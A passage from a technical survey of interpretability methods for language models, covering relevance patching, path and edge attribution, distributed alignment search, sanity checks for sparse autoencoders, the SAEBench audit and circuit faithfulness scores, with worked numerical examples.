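Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula of attribution patching but computes the gradient differently. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) adapted the rules for computing it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. Arora and colleagues, who developed the same approach at the same time, describe it as taking gradients through a replacement model. The replacement model gives the same output on the prompt but treats some quantities as constants, or "freezes" them, so no gradient flows through them.

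- **Normalisers** rescale a vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. RelP freezes the divisor.
- **Activation functions** in many MLP blocks multiply a value $x$ by a gate that depends on $x$, as in SiLU, $x \cdot \sigma(x)$. RelP freezes the gate $\sigma(x)$ and lets the gradient flow through $x$.
- **Attention weights** determine how much a head takes from each token. RelP freezes them and lets the gradient flow through the information that the head copies.
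- **Products** of two vectors occur in gated MLP blocks, where both factors depend on the input. RelP halves the gradient here, which is called the half rule.

The half rule prevents double counting. If both factors of a product equal $x$ and $x = 3$, the product is 9. The gradient is $2x = 6$, and multiplying it by the input gives 18, twice the output. Halving the gradient to 3 before multiplying gives 9. Arora and colleagues prove that the same doubling happens in every gated MLP block once the other parts are frozen, so without the half rule a path through three blocks would count eight times.

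RelP can handle saturation through its rule for activation functions. We can write $\min(a, 1)$ as $a$ times the factor $\min(a, 1)/a$, which is one third at $a = 3$. Freezing this factor gives $\tfrac{1}{3} \times (0 - 3) = -1$, the right answer. But RelP doesn't do better on every patch of this unit.

| Patch | True effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, ten steps | Frozen factor |
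|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.2 | −1 |
| 0 to 3 | +1 | +3 | +0.9 | +3 |
| 3 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the patch from 0 to 3, the frozen factor is 1, the limit of $\min(a, 1)/a$ as $a$ approaches 0. The frozen factor is exact for a patch to zero because it is the slope of the line from the current point to the origin.

RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, like attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with measured effects on 100 John-and-Mary prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with these effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Because RelP freezes the attention weights, it gives a score of zero to any unit that acts only by changing where a head attends. Its rules also depend on the architecture, so a researcher has to choose them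 for each kind of model.

### Checking and correcting the estimates

A researcher can use the estimates to decide which units to patch exactly. Kramár and colleagues measure the true effect of each unit, starting with the highest-ranked, which shows which estimates were too high. To look for important units whose estimates were too low, they patch random groups of the remaining units. If these groups have little effect, the researchers can put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they have missed.

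Other researchers have studied where the errors come from. The obvious suspect is the nonlinearity at the patched unit itself, but Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after it. Correcting for the curvature of the unit's own activation function gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion instead:

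$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

The correction term uses the matrix $H$, which holds the second derivatives of the output measure, so it accounts for the response of the whole network. Computing it takes one more backward pass for each unit. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest measured effect on the John-and-Mary task but ranked 27th by attribution patching, and 12th with the correction.

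The correction can also increase the error. On the same task in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error for the five most important heads from 22 to 47 per cent, because the patch was too large to approximate from the curvature at one end. Splitting the patch into five steps reduced the error to 18 per cent. In the $\min(a, 1)$ example, a single correction at $a = 3$ would do nothing, since both the slope and the curvature are zero there.

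*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact patching on some units to correct the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, the errors for many units have the same sign. The researchers measure a small sample of units exactly, take the median error, and shift the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the rest of their compute to measure the units with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using all the compute on the largest estimates.

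### Following the paths

A unit's score doesn't show how much of its effect on the output is direct and how much passes through other units. Suppose unit A feeds unit B, with $B = 2A$, and the output is $A + 3B$. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 7. Of this, 1 comes directly from A and 6 comes through B, which rises from 0 to 2.

Activation patching gives A a score of 7 and B a score of 6. These scores add up to 13, although the output changed by only 7, because A's score includes A's effect through B. A researcher with only these two scores can't tell whether A and B work independently or one after the other.

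Path patching separates the routes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they traced how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary. They choose one sending head and a set of receivers, then run the model four times:

1. They run the model on the original prompt and store the activations.
2. They do the same on a second prompt, in which three unrelated names replace the original ones.
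3. They run the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the second prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values. They record what the receivers would compute.
4. They run the original prompt once more, setting only the receivers to the recorded values, and measure the output.

In the small example, sending from A to B gives B the value 2. Running the model with A at 0 and B at 2 gives an output of 6. If the receiver is instead the output, and B is frozen at 0, the result is 1.

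Whether a route through the model counts as "direct" depends on which components the researcher freezes. Wang and colleagues froze the other attention heads but recomputed the MLP blocks, so a route through an MLP block counted as direct.

The researchers started at the logits and worked backwards. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the choice of name, and three of these copied "Mary" to the output. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that act through the queries of these three, and found four that steer them away from the repeated name, "John". These four heads act mainly by changing where other heads attend, an influence RelP would miss because it freezes the attention weights.

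Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. Suppose a network has two blocks, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and each adds its output to the residual stream. Its full output is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each of the four copies of the input $x$ starts a different path. To test the claim that $f_1$ ignores the output of $f_0$, we replace only $x_3$ with another input. If the claim is right, the final output won't change.

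Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. In a two-layer model, the paths in that account explained 28 per cent of the heads' effect on the model's loss. The figure rose to 49 per cent when they revised the account, mainly by adding paths in which first-layer heads pass on the token at their current position.

The effects of separate paths may not add up to the total effect. If the output in the first example could not rise above 5, the direct path alone would still give 1 and the path through B alone would give 5, but changing A would give 5 in total instead of 6. The number of paths is also an obstacle. Each block can be on a path or not, so the 24 attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small give about 17 million paths, even without counting heads and token positions separately.

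### Scoring every edge

Most automated methods therefore score edges, the connections between two units, instead of whole paths. This works because a unit's input is a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream, so a researcher can change one term of the sum for one unit without changing it for the others. An early method, automated circuit discovery (ACDC), works backwards from the output and tests edges by patching them. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) explains that this takes a separate forward pass for every edge.

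Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from unit $u$ to unit $v$, it multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \nabla_{\text{in}(v)} m \cdot (u' - u)$$

In the example, the edge from A to the output scores 1, while the edges from A to B and from B to the output each score 6. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges, for instance by searching for the smallest set that preserves the behaviour. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

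EAP relies on a gradient, so it doesn't work with some output measures, such as KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is zero before any change and can only rise, so its gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses measures such as the logit difference with EAP.

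EAP has the same problem with saturation as attribution patching. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several steps. It has the same two versions, one that varies the input and one that varies the activations of one layer at a time.

In the version of information flow routes that Mueller and colleagues tested, an edge counts as important if the vector that one unit writes closely resembles the vector that the next unit reads. The method uses neither gradients nor a second prompt. It shows which units supply most of a later unit's input, but not whether that input affects the choice between "are" and "is", so a head that registers "a verb comes next" could rank highly. Mueller and colleagues class the method as non-causal.

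All of these scores measure edges one at a time, so they can miss backups. Learned masks give each edge a number between 0 and 1 that determines how often or how fully it is ablated. Training adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the model's output while keeping as few edges as possible, and the researcher then rounds each number to "in" or "out". Mueller and colleagues used a method called uniform gradient sampling, which needed too much memory for the larger models in their benchmark.

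A learned mask can still leave out part of a mechanism. With an OR gate like the one described earlier, the penalty on edges favours keeping one unit and dropping the other. Shapley values would be positive for both. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit's Shapley value as the average change from adding it to every possible subset of the other units. In the OR gate, adding either unit first raises the logit difference from −3 to +3, and adding the other unit second changes nothing, so each gets a score of 3. But the number of subsets doubles with every extra unit, so in practice researchers have to approximate these values.

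### Distributed alignment search

The methods described so far return units or connections that a researcher still has to interpret. With distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher instead starts with a concept and searches for the directions in an activation that represent it.

The researcher first writes a hypothesis as a small causal model. In the running example, the hypothesis might be that the subject determines a variable, "number", which determines the verb. The hypothesis predicts what should happen if the variable takes its value from another prompt. If the model is processing "The parents" but "number" comes from "The teacher", the next word should be "is".

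Mueller and colleagues give a less obvious example with two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one, which is needed in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If we run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the value of its "carry" variable with the one from 30 + 47, the hypothesis predicts the answer 32 instead of 42.

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so DAS learns a rotation of the activation, meaning a new set of perpendicular axes. It assigns the first $k$ axes to the concept and exchanges only the coordinates along them:

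$$h_{\text{new}} = h + QQ^\top(h' - h)$$

The columns of $Q$ are the $k$ chosen directions, $h$ is the activation on the first prompt, and $h'$ is the activation on the second. The result matches $h'$ along the chosen directions and $h$ along all the others.

Suppose an activation has two neurons and represents grammatical number along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The prompt "The parents" gives the activation (3, 4), whose components are 5 along this direction and 0 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). "The teacher" gives (−7, −1), whose components are −5 and 5. Replacing only the number component for "The parents" with the one for "The teacher" gives (−3, −4), whose components are −5 and 0, as intended. Replacing the first neuron's value instead gives (−7, 4), whose components are −1 and 8. This changes the number only partly and raises the other component above its value on either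 prompt.

The directions start out random and perpendicular. Training runs the model on many pairs of prompts, makes the swap, and adjusts the directions so that the output matches the prediction more often. The language model itself doesn't change. The researcher also has to choose where in the model to look, and Mueller and colleagues try a few token positions at each layer.

The pairs have to separate the concept from others that change with it. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a model might store the position of the right answer or the letter that labels it. Suppose one question has choices labelled A to D, and the right answer to a second question is its second choice, labelled Q. Swapping the position from the second question into the first should produce "B", while swapping the letter should produce "Q". If both questions used the labels A to D, both swaps would produce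 "B", so the results couldn't be used to distinguish the two concepts.

The same procedure can test SAE features and neurons. Their directions are already fixed, so Mueller and colleagues learn a mask that selects which ones to swap. DAS can choose any directions, which gives it an advantage over a fixed dictionary, but this flexibility means it might also find directions that control the output but that the model doesn't normally use.

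### What each method needs and returns

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Paired prompts | A measured effect for one unit | One forward pass per unit |
| Attribution patching | Paired prompts | An estimated effect for every unit | Two forward passes, one backward |
| Integrated gradients on activations | Paired prompts | An estimated effect for every unit | Forward and backward passes for each step and layer |
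| RelP | Paired prompts, rules for the architecture | An estimated effect for every unit | Two forward passes, one backward |
| Path patching | Paired prompts, a sender and receivers | A measured effect for a path | Four forward passes |
| EAP | Paired prompts | A score for every edge | Two forward passes, one backward |
| EAP-IG on inputs | Paired prompts | A score for every edge | Forward and backward passes for each step |
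| Information flow routes | A single prompt | A set of edges | One forward pass |
| Learned masks | Many paired prompts | A set of edges | A training run |
| DAS | A hypothesis, many paired prompts, a layer and a position | A subspace | A training run for each location |

The compute figures are for one pair of prompts, except for learned masks and DAS, which train on many pairs. These methods need a trained dictionary only when the units are SAE features. In that case, Marks and colleagues score the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the features.

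Paired prompts are easy to write for grammar exercises but hard to find for ordinary text. For single prompts, Marks et al. and Arora et al. use zero in place of the unit's value on the second prompt, so the score estimates the effect of switching the unit off. Zero is the usual value for an SAE feature, but it may be rare for a neuron.

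## Tests with a known answer and tests against random controls

The true features of a large language model are unknown, so researchers cannot directly check whether an SAE has found them. Instead, they test SAEs on small models and artificial data whose features they know, or compare a trained SAE with a substitute that has had much less chance to learn anything meaningful.

### Artificial data

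In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with 100 coordinates. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200 random directions. The researchers gave their SAEs 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

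When all the true features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found only 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

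An SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features because it has so many to combine. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 of them will come fairly close to most activations. So a rare concept behind an output may have no feature of its own, even in an SAE with a good reconstruction score.

TopK's success also depends on the number of active features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment, in which TopK found 98.4 per cent of the true features when 20 were active but 23.4 per cent when 50 were.

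### Matched features that never activate

An SAE feature may point in the right direction but not be active at the right time. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The network dropped the ten least important features and kept the other 22. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the compressed activations and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the closest direction, ignoring sign. Bal counted a true feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.9.

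Bal then presented each true feature alone 500 times. Bal called a match causally inert if the matched SAE feature was never active, because switching it off could not affect the output. In a deliberately poor SAE with 13 active features, 17 of the 22 matches (77 per cent) were inert. Only about 11 per cent of the features passed the 0.9 bar in this SAE, so most of the 17 can't have passed it, although the paper's abstract says they did.

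Bal later retrained both SAEs with stricter control over the computation, and counted only matches that passed the bar:

| | Good SAE, 4 active features | Poor SAE, 13 active features |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered but inert | 2 | 3 |

The poor SAE's recovery rate went from about a tenth of the features to most of them, so none of these rates is a stable estimate.

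All five inert matches had the same cause. As in the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, the network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. True features 1 and 8 were one such pair, and the good SAE had a single feature for their line. Bal ignored signs when scoring matches, so this SAE feature counted as a near-perfect match for both. But SAE coefficients can't be negative, so the SAE feature was always active for true feature 1 and never for true feature 8. A rule that considered signs would have rejected all five matches, so Bal's scoring rule explains this result better than any fault in the SAE's training.

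Bal could still use the same SAE feature to produce feature 8. Forcing its coefficient to a negative value raised feature 8 in the output by 310 times the average change in the other features. An SAE feature's direction can thus be effective for changing an output even if the SAE feature's activation never indicates that the true feature is present.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, using example prompts to estimate each concept's direction. Only seven concepts had a match, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5. One of the seven matches was inert, but seven is too few to estimate how often matches are inert.

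### Formal languages

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and very simple English sentences. Because the researchers wrote the grammars, they knew what a model had to keep track of. In the arithmetic language, for example, the operator comes first, so "+ × 2 3" needs one more expression to complete the sum.

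One SAE feature was active exactly when one more expression was needed. The researchers fixed its coefficient at its largest value, at zero, or at minus its largest value, and let the model finish the sequence. If the model used this feature to count, these changes should have made it stop too early or too late. In the four examples they report, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model wrote the right number every time. Changing a feature that was active only on adjectives also had no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech.

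The model may not use these features at all, or other features may carry the same information and compensate for the change, as in an OR gate. Changing one feature at a time can't distinguish the two explanations. Either way, changing a single feature may have no measurable effect on the output, even if that feature tracks a concept perfectly.

Menon and colleagues propose adding a third term to the training loss. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the SAE coefficients for two similar tokens in a sequence, and let $g$ be the rest of the model, which turns coefficients into logits. The new term is the mean squared difference between these two quantities:

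$$g\big(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda)z_2\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\, g(z_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z_2)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the logit for a noun is 4 after the first token and 0 after the second. If $\lambda = 0.75$, mixing 75% of the first token's coefficients with 25% of the second's should give a logit of 3. A partial change in the coefficients is meant to cause a proportionate change in the output.

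With this term, the SAEs for the English model had features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as predicted. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of parts of speech shifted. The method also found no such features for brackets or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues suggest that the new term biases training towards features with a nearly linear effect on the logits. In their grammar a noun follows every adjective, but choosing a closing bracket requires attention to earlier tokens. The same bias might keep the method from finding features for subject-verb agreement in sentences that begin "The secretaries near the cars", where the model also has to use an earlier word.

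### What carries over to large models

Tests on small models can prove that something is possible, such as good reconstruction with the wrong features, but they can't show how often it happens in large models. Bal declines to predict that the rates from toy models will transfer, while Menon and colleagues expect their main finding to carry over but warn of complications in natural language.

The ranking of SAE types on artificial data may not carry over to real models either. TopK was by far the best SAE on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but on activations from Gemma 2 2B it was no easier to distinguish from random controls than the other types. Artificial activations of this kind are also built as sums of fixed directions. If a large model doesn't store its features that way, an SAE's success on the artificial data is weak evidence that it can find that model's features.

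### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of control, each with one part restricted to random values:

- In the first, the feature directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder and the constants can learn.
- In the second, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the third, the encoder's directions are random and fixed. These largely determine what activates each feature, while the thresholds and the decoder can learn.

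The researchers scored the controls and ordinary SAEs on several tests. Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can identify a concept, such as a profession or a language, from one or five SAE features. For causal editing, they used a test called RAVEL, which copies selected coefficients from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the intended change succeeds and how well everything else is preserved.

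These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Score | Ordinary SAE | Directions fixed | Directions near random start | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

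They also measured how well another language model, given a feature's label, could predict which texts activate the feature. The ordinary SAE scored 0.90, and the control whose directions stay near their random starting values scored 0.88. So this control did about as well as the ordinary SAE on labels and causal editing, but not on reconstruction or probing.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls "match" trained SAEs, but they take the best of the three controls separately for each test. No single control matches the ordinary SAE on everything. In 30 comparisons across three layers of two models, the ordinary SAE did significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on probing with one feature in 21, and on causal editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

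The most successful control is also less random than it sounds, because training can change its directions considerably. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a perpendicular component of 0.6, and training can point that component anywhere. This leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. But raising the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the perpendicular component to about 0.31, only lowered the score for causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68 and the score for probing with one feature from 0.66 to 0.64.

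Causal editing was even less informative in the other two layers, where ordinary SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the controls 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it makes none of the intended change but preserves everything else, so scores this close to 0.5 are weak evidence that an SAE's features control anything. One control for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE.

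### SAEs on random models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A random model can't predict text, so its features can't explain how a trained model chooses "are" over "is".

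Labels for the random models' features still predicted the features' activations. In Pythia-6.9B, the accuracy curves for the trained and random models overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap in label scores was wider in the smallest models.

Features for single words probably explain much of this. A random model still gives the word "papers" a similar vector each time it occurs, so it is easy for an SAE to find a feature for "papers" and for another model to label it. When Heap and colleagues ran a trained model with each occurrence of a token replaced by a new random vector, label scores fell to about chance.

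Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with one measure, how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different words but still had accurate labels. In random models, features mostly stayed limited to one or a few tokens. A clear label for a single word is therefore weak evidence of a learned computation, and the evidence is stronger when the label holds across many different words.

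In a March 2025 update to *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues replied with their own comparison on Pythia-1B. SAEs trained on the real model generally scored significantly higher than those trained on a random one, except on targeted probe perturbation, which measures how selectively the removal of features damages a classifier. They warn against reading much into that exception, because the classifiers were already much less accurate on the random model. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

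### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE found a model's true features, retraining it from a different random starting point (seed) should give the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

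Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap and longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs.

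Features that appeared in only one SAE had lower label scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label was accurate. Its nearest partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and an unrelated label. A feature can therefore have a good label and still be missing from a second SAE.

This instability might matter little if the unstable features had little effect. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface forms. But in models with one dominant direction, Delisle and Tan found that the features whose removal did the most damage were often the least likely to recur.

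Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. Suppose one SAE has four perpendicular features. Another SAE could have four perpendicular features that span the same four-dimensional space, each with a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 to each of the first four. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, the two SAEs would share none of these features, although both had captured the same information.

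The result of an intervention holds even if other SAEs don't find the same feature. If removing a "plural nouns" feature lowers the logit difference between "are" and "is", then changing the activation along that direction has that effect, whatever a second SAE contains. But the experiment doesn't establish that "plural nouns" is a unit the model uses, since another SAE might divide the same information into "several people" and "several objects". If the individual features don't recur but their subspace does, it's safer to attribute the output to the subspace. Even when a feature does recur, its label may be wrong. Recurrence also has to be tested across different seeds, and Paulo and Belrose report that all the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

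### SAEBench and its audit

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because researchers had mostly judged new SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. SAEBench also covers label accuracy, probing, feature absorption, RAVEL and the removal of dangerous biological knowledge. They argue that no single number can summarise an SAE, since the best SAE depends on the task.

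The other two tests measure how well an SAE separates related concepts. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which learns to rely on gender as well as profession. Researchers remove the SAE features most associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

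$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

$A$ is the accuracy at identifying the profession, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on that task. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent and $A_{\text{best}}$ is 90 per cent, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. Researchers remove the features most important to one classifier and compare its drop in accuracy with the average drop for the others. If the "nurse" classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose an average of 3, the score is 0.17. Both tests measure the effect on classifiers that researchers trained on the activations, not on the model's next token, so even a perfect score would not show that a feature caused an output.

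In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, a benchmark he had helped develop. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed. From the variation in scores, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
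|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

For TPP with 50 features removed, two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the whole average score.

Averaging over more runs would reduce this noise, but Chanin also found errors that averaging can't fix. When he tested SAEs at successive points in training, SCR and TPP scores with 500 features removed fell as training continued, as if training made the SAEs worse. For two of the four SAEs, SCR fell even with 10 features removed. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that had recovered the true features less well got higher SCR scores when many features were removed. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using either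 test to evaluate SAEs.

The other tests were better but were still poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, including the part of RAVEL that measures the intended change, a different variant ranked first for each seed. Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test overall.

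The audit weakens some earlier rankings of SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues name four tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Two are SCR and TPP, and the others are RAVEL and feature absorption. Chanin left feature absorption out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific fault.

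## Tests that remove everything outside a circuit

To measure the faithfulness of a proposed circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it and checks what share of the behaviour remains. Completeness is the share that remains when the researcher instead ablates the circuit and leaves the other units running, and a lower score is better.

### The two formulas

Marks and colleagues compute both shares from the logit difference, averaged over many prompts:

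$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average for the full model, $m(C)$ is the average when only the circuit runs normally, $m(M \setminus C)$ is the average when only the units outside the circuit do, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average with every unit ablated.

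Suppose the full model gives a logit difference of 3, and the model with everything ablated gives 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 2.5, its faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the other units alone give 1, its completeness is (1 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.2. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Without subtracting the fully ablated model's 0.5, an empty circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17, instead of 0.

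The two scores need not add up to 1. In the OR gate from earlier, either A or B is enough to produce "are". If A and B are the only candidates for the circuit, the circuit {A} has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, because B still produces "are" when A is off. This is a bad completeness score, and it shows that the circuit is missing the backup, B. But if the circuit also includes C, the unit that A and B both feed, ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour. Completeness then falls to 0, and the score no longer shows that B is missing.

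Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the feature for words like "team", which promotes "is", may give "are" a larger lead over "is" than the full model does. Errors on different prompts can also cancel, because the averaging comes before the division. A circuit that gives 5 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half has the same faithfulness as one that gives 3 on all of them.

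### The first comparison with neurons

Marks and colleagues used these scores to argue for SAE features. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M on four kinds of sentence, from ones that begin "The parents" to ones that begin "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. They ranked the features with integrated gradients, kept those above a threshold, and tested the resulting circuits on new sentences. To ablate a unit, they set it to its average value at that token position.

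Fewer than 100 nodes, each representing one feature at one token position, were enough to explain most of the behaviour. When the researchers repeated the procedure with neurons, they needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. In the completeness tests, ablating a few features eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, but it took hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

Feature circuits could also include the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes. An error node is a whole unlabelled vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron can. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neuron circuits unfair, and they tested the feature circuits without error nodes as well. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did limited harm, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness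 that any feature circuit could reach. The completeness result is less open to this objection, since ablating a few features was enough even with all the errors left in place.

Second, the researchers ablated nothing before layer 2. Units in the earliest layers mostly respond to particular words, so a circuit found on sentences about parents has no early features for a new noun such as "secretaries". Leaving the early layers intact avoids penalising the circuit for this, but the count of 100 nodes therefore omits whatever the model uses to recognise the nouns.

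A circuit small enough to read can also explain much less than these averages suggest. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get a circuit they could label by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it covered about a fifth of the behaviour. Its features suggest a plausible mechanism with two routes to the verb. In one, early features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. In the other, features that detect the boundary of a clause or phrase help move the number to the end of that clause or phrase, where the model uses it to predict the verb.

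### Neurons before and after the down-projection

Marks and colleagues built their neuron circuits from the coordinates of the same vectors they had trained the SAEs on: attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. None of these has meaningful axes. Arora and colleagues instead tested the MLP activations as they are before being projected down to the MLP output.

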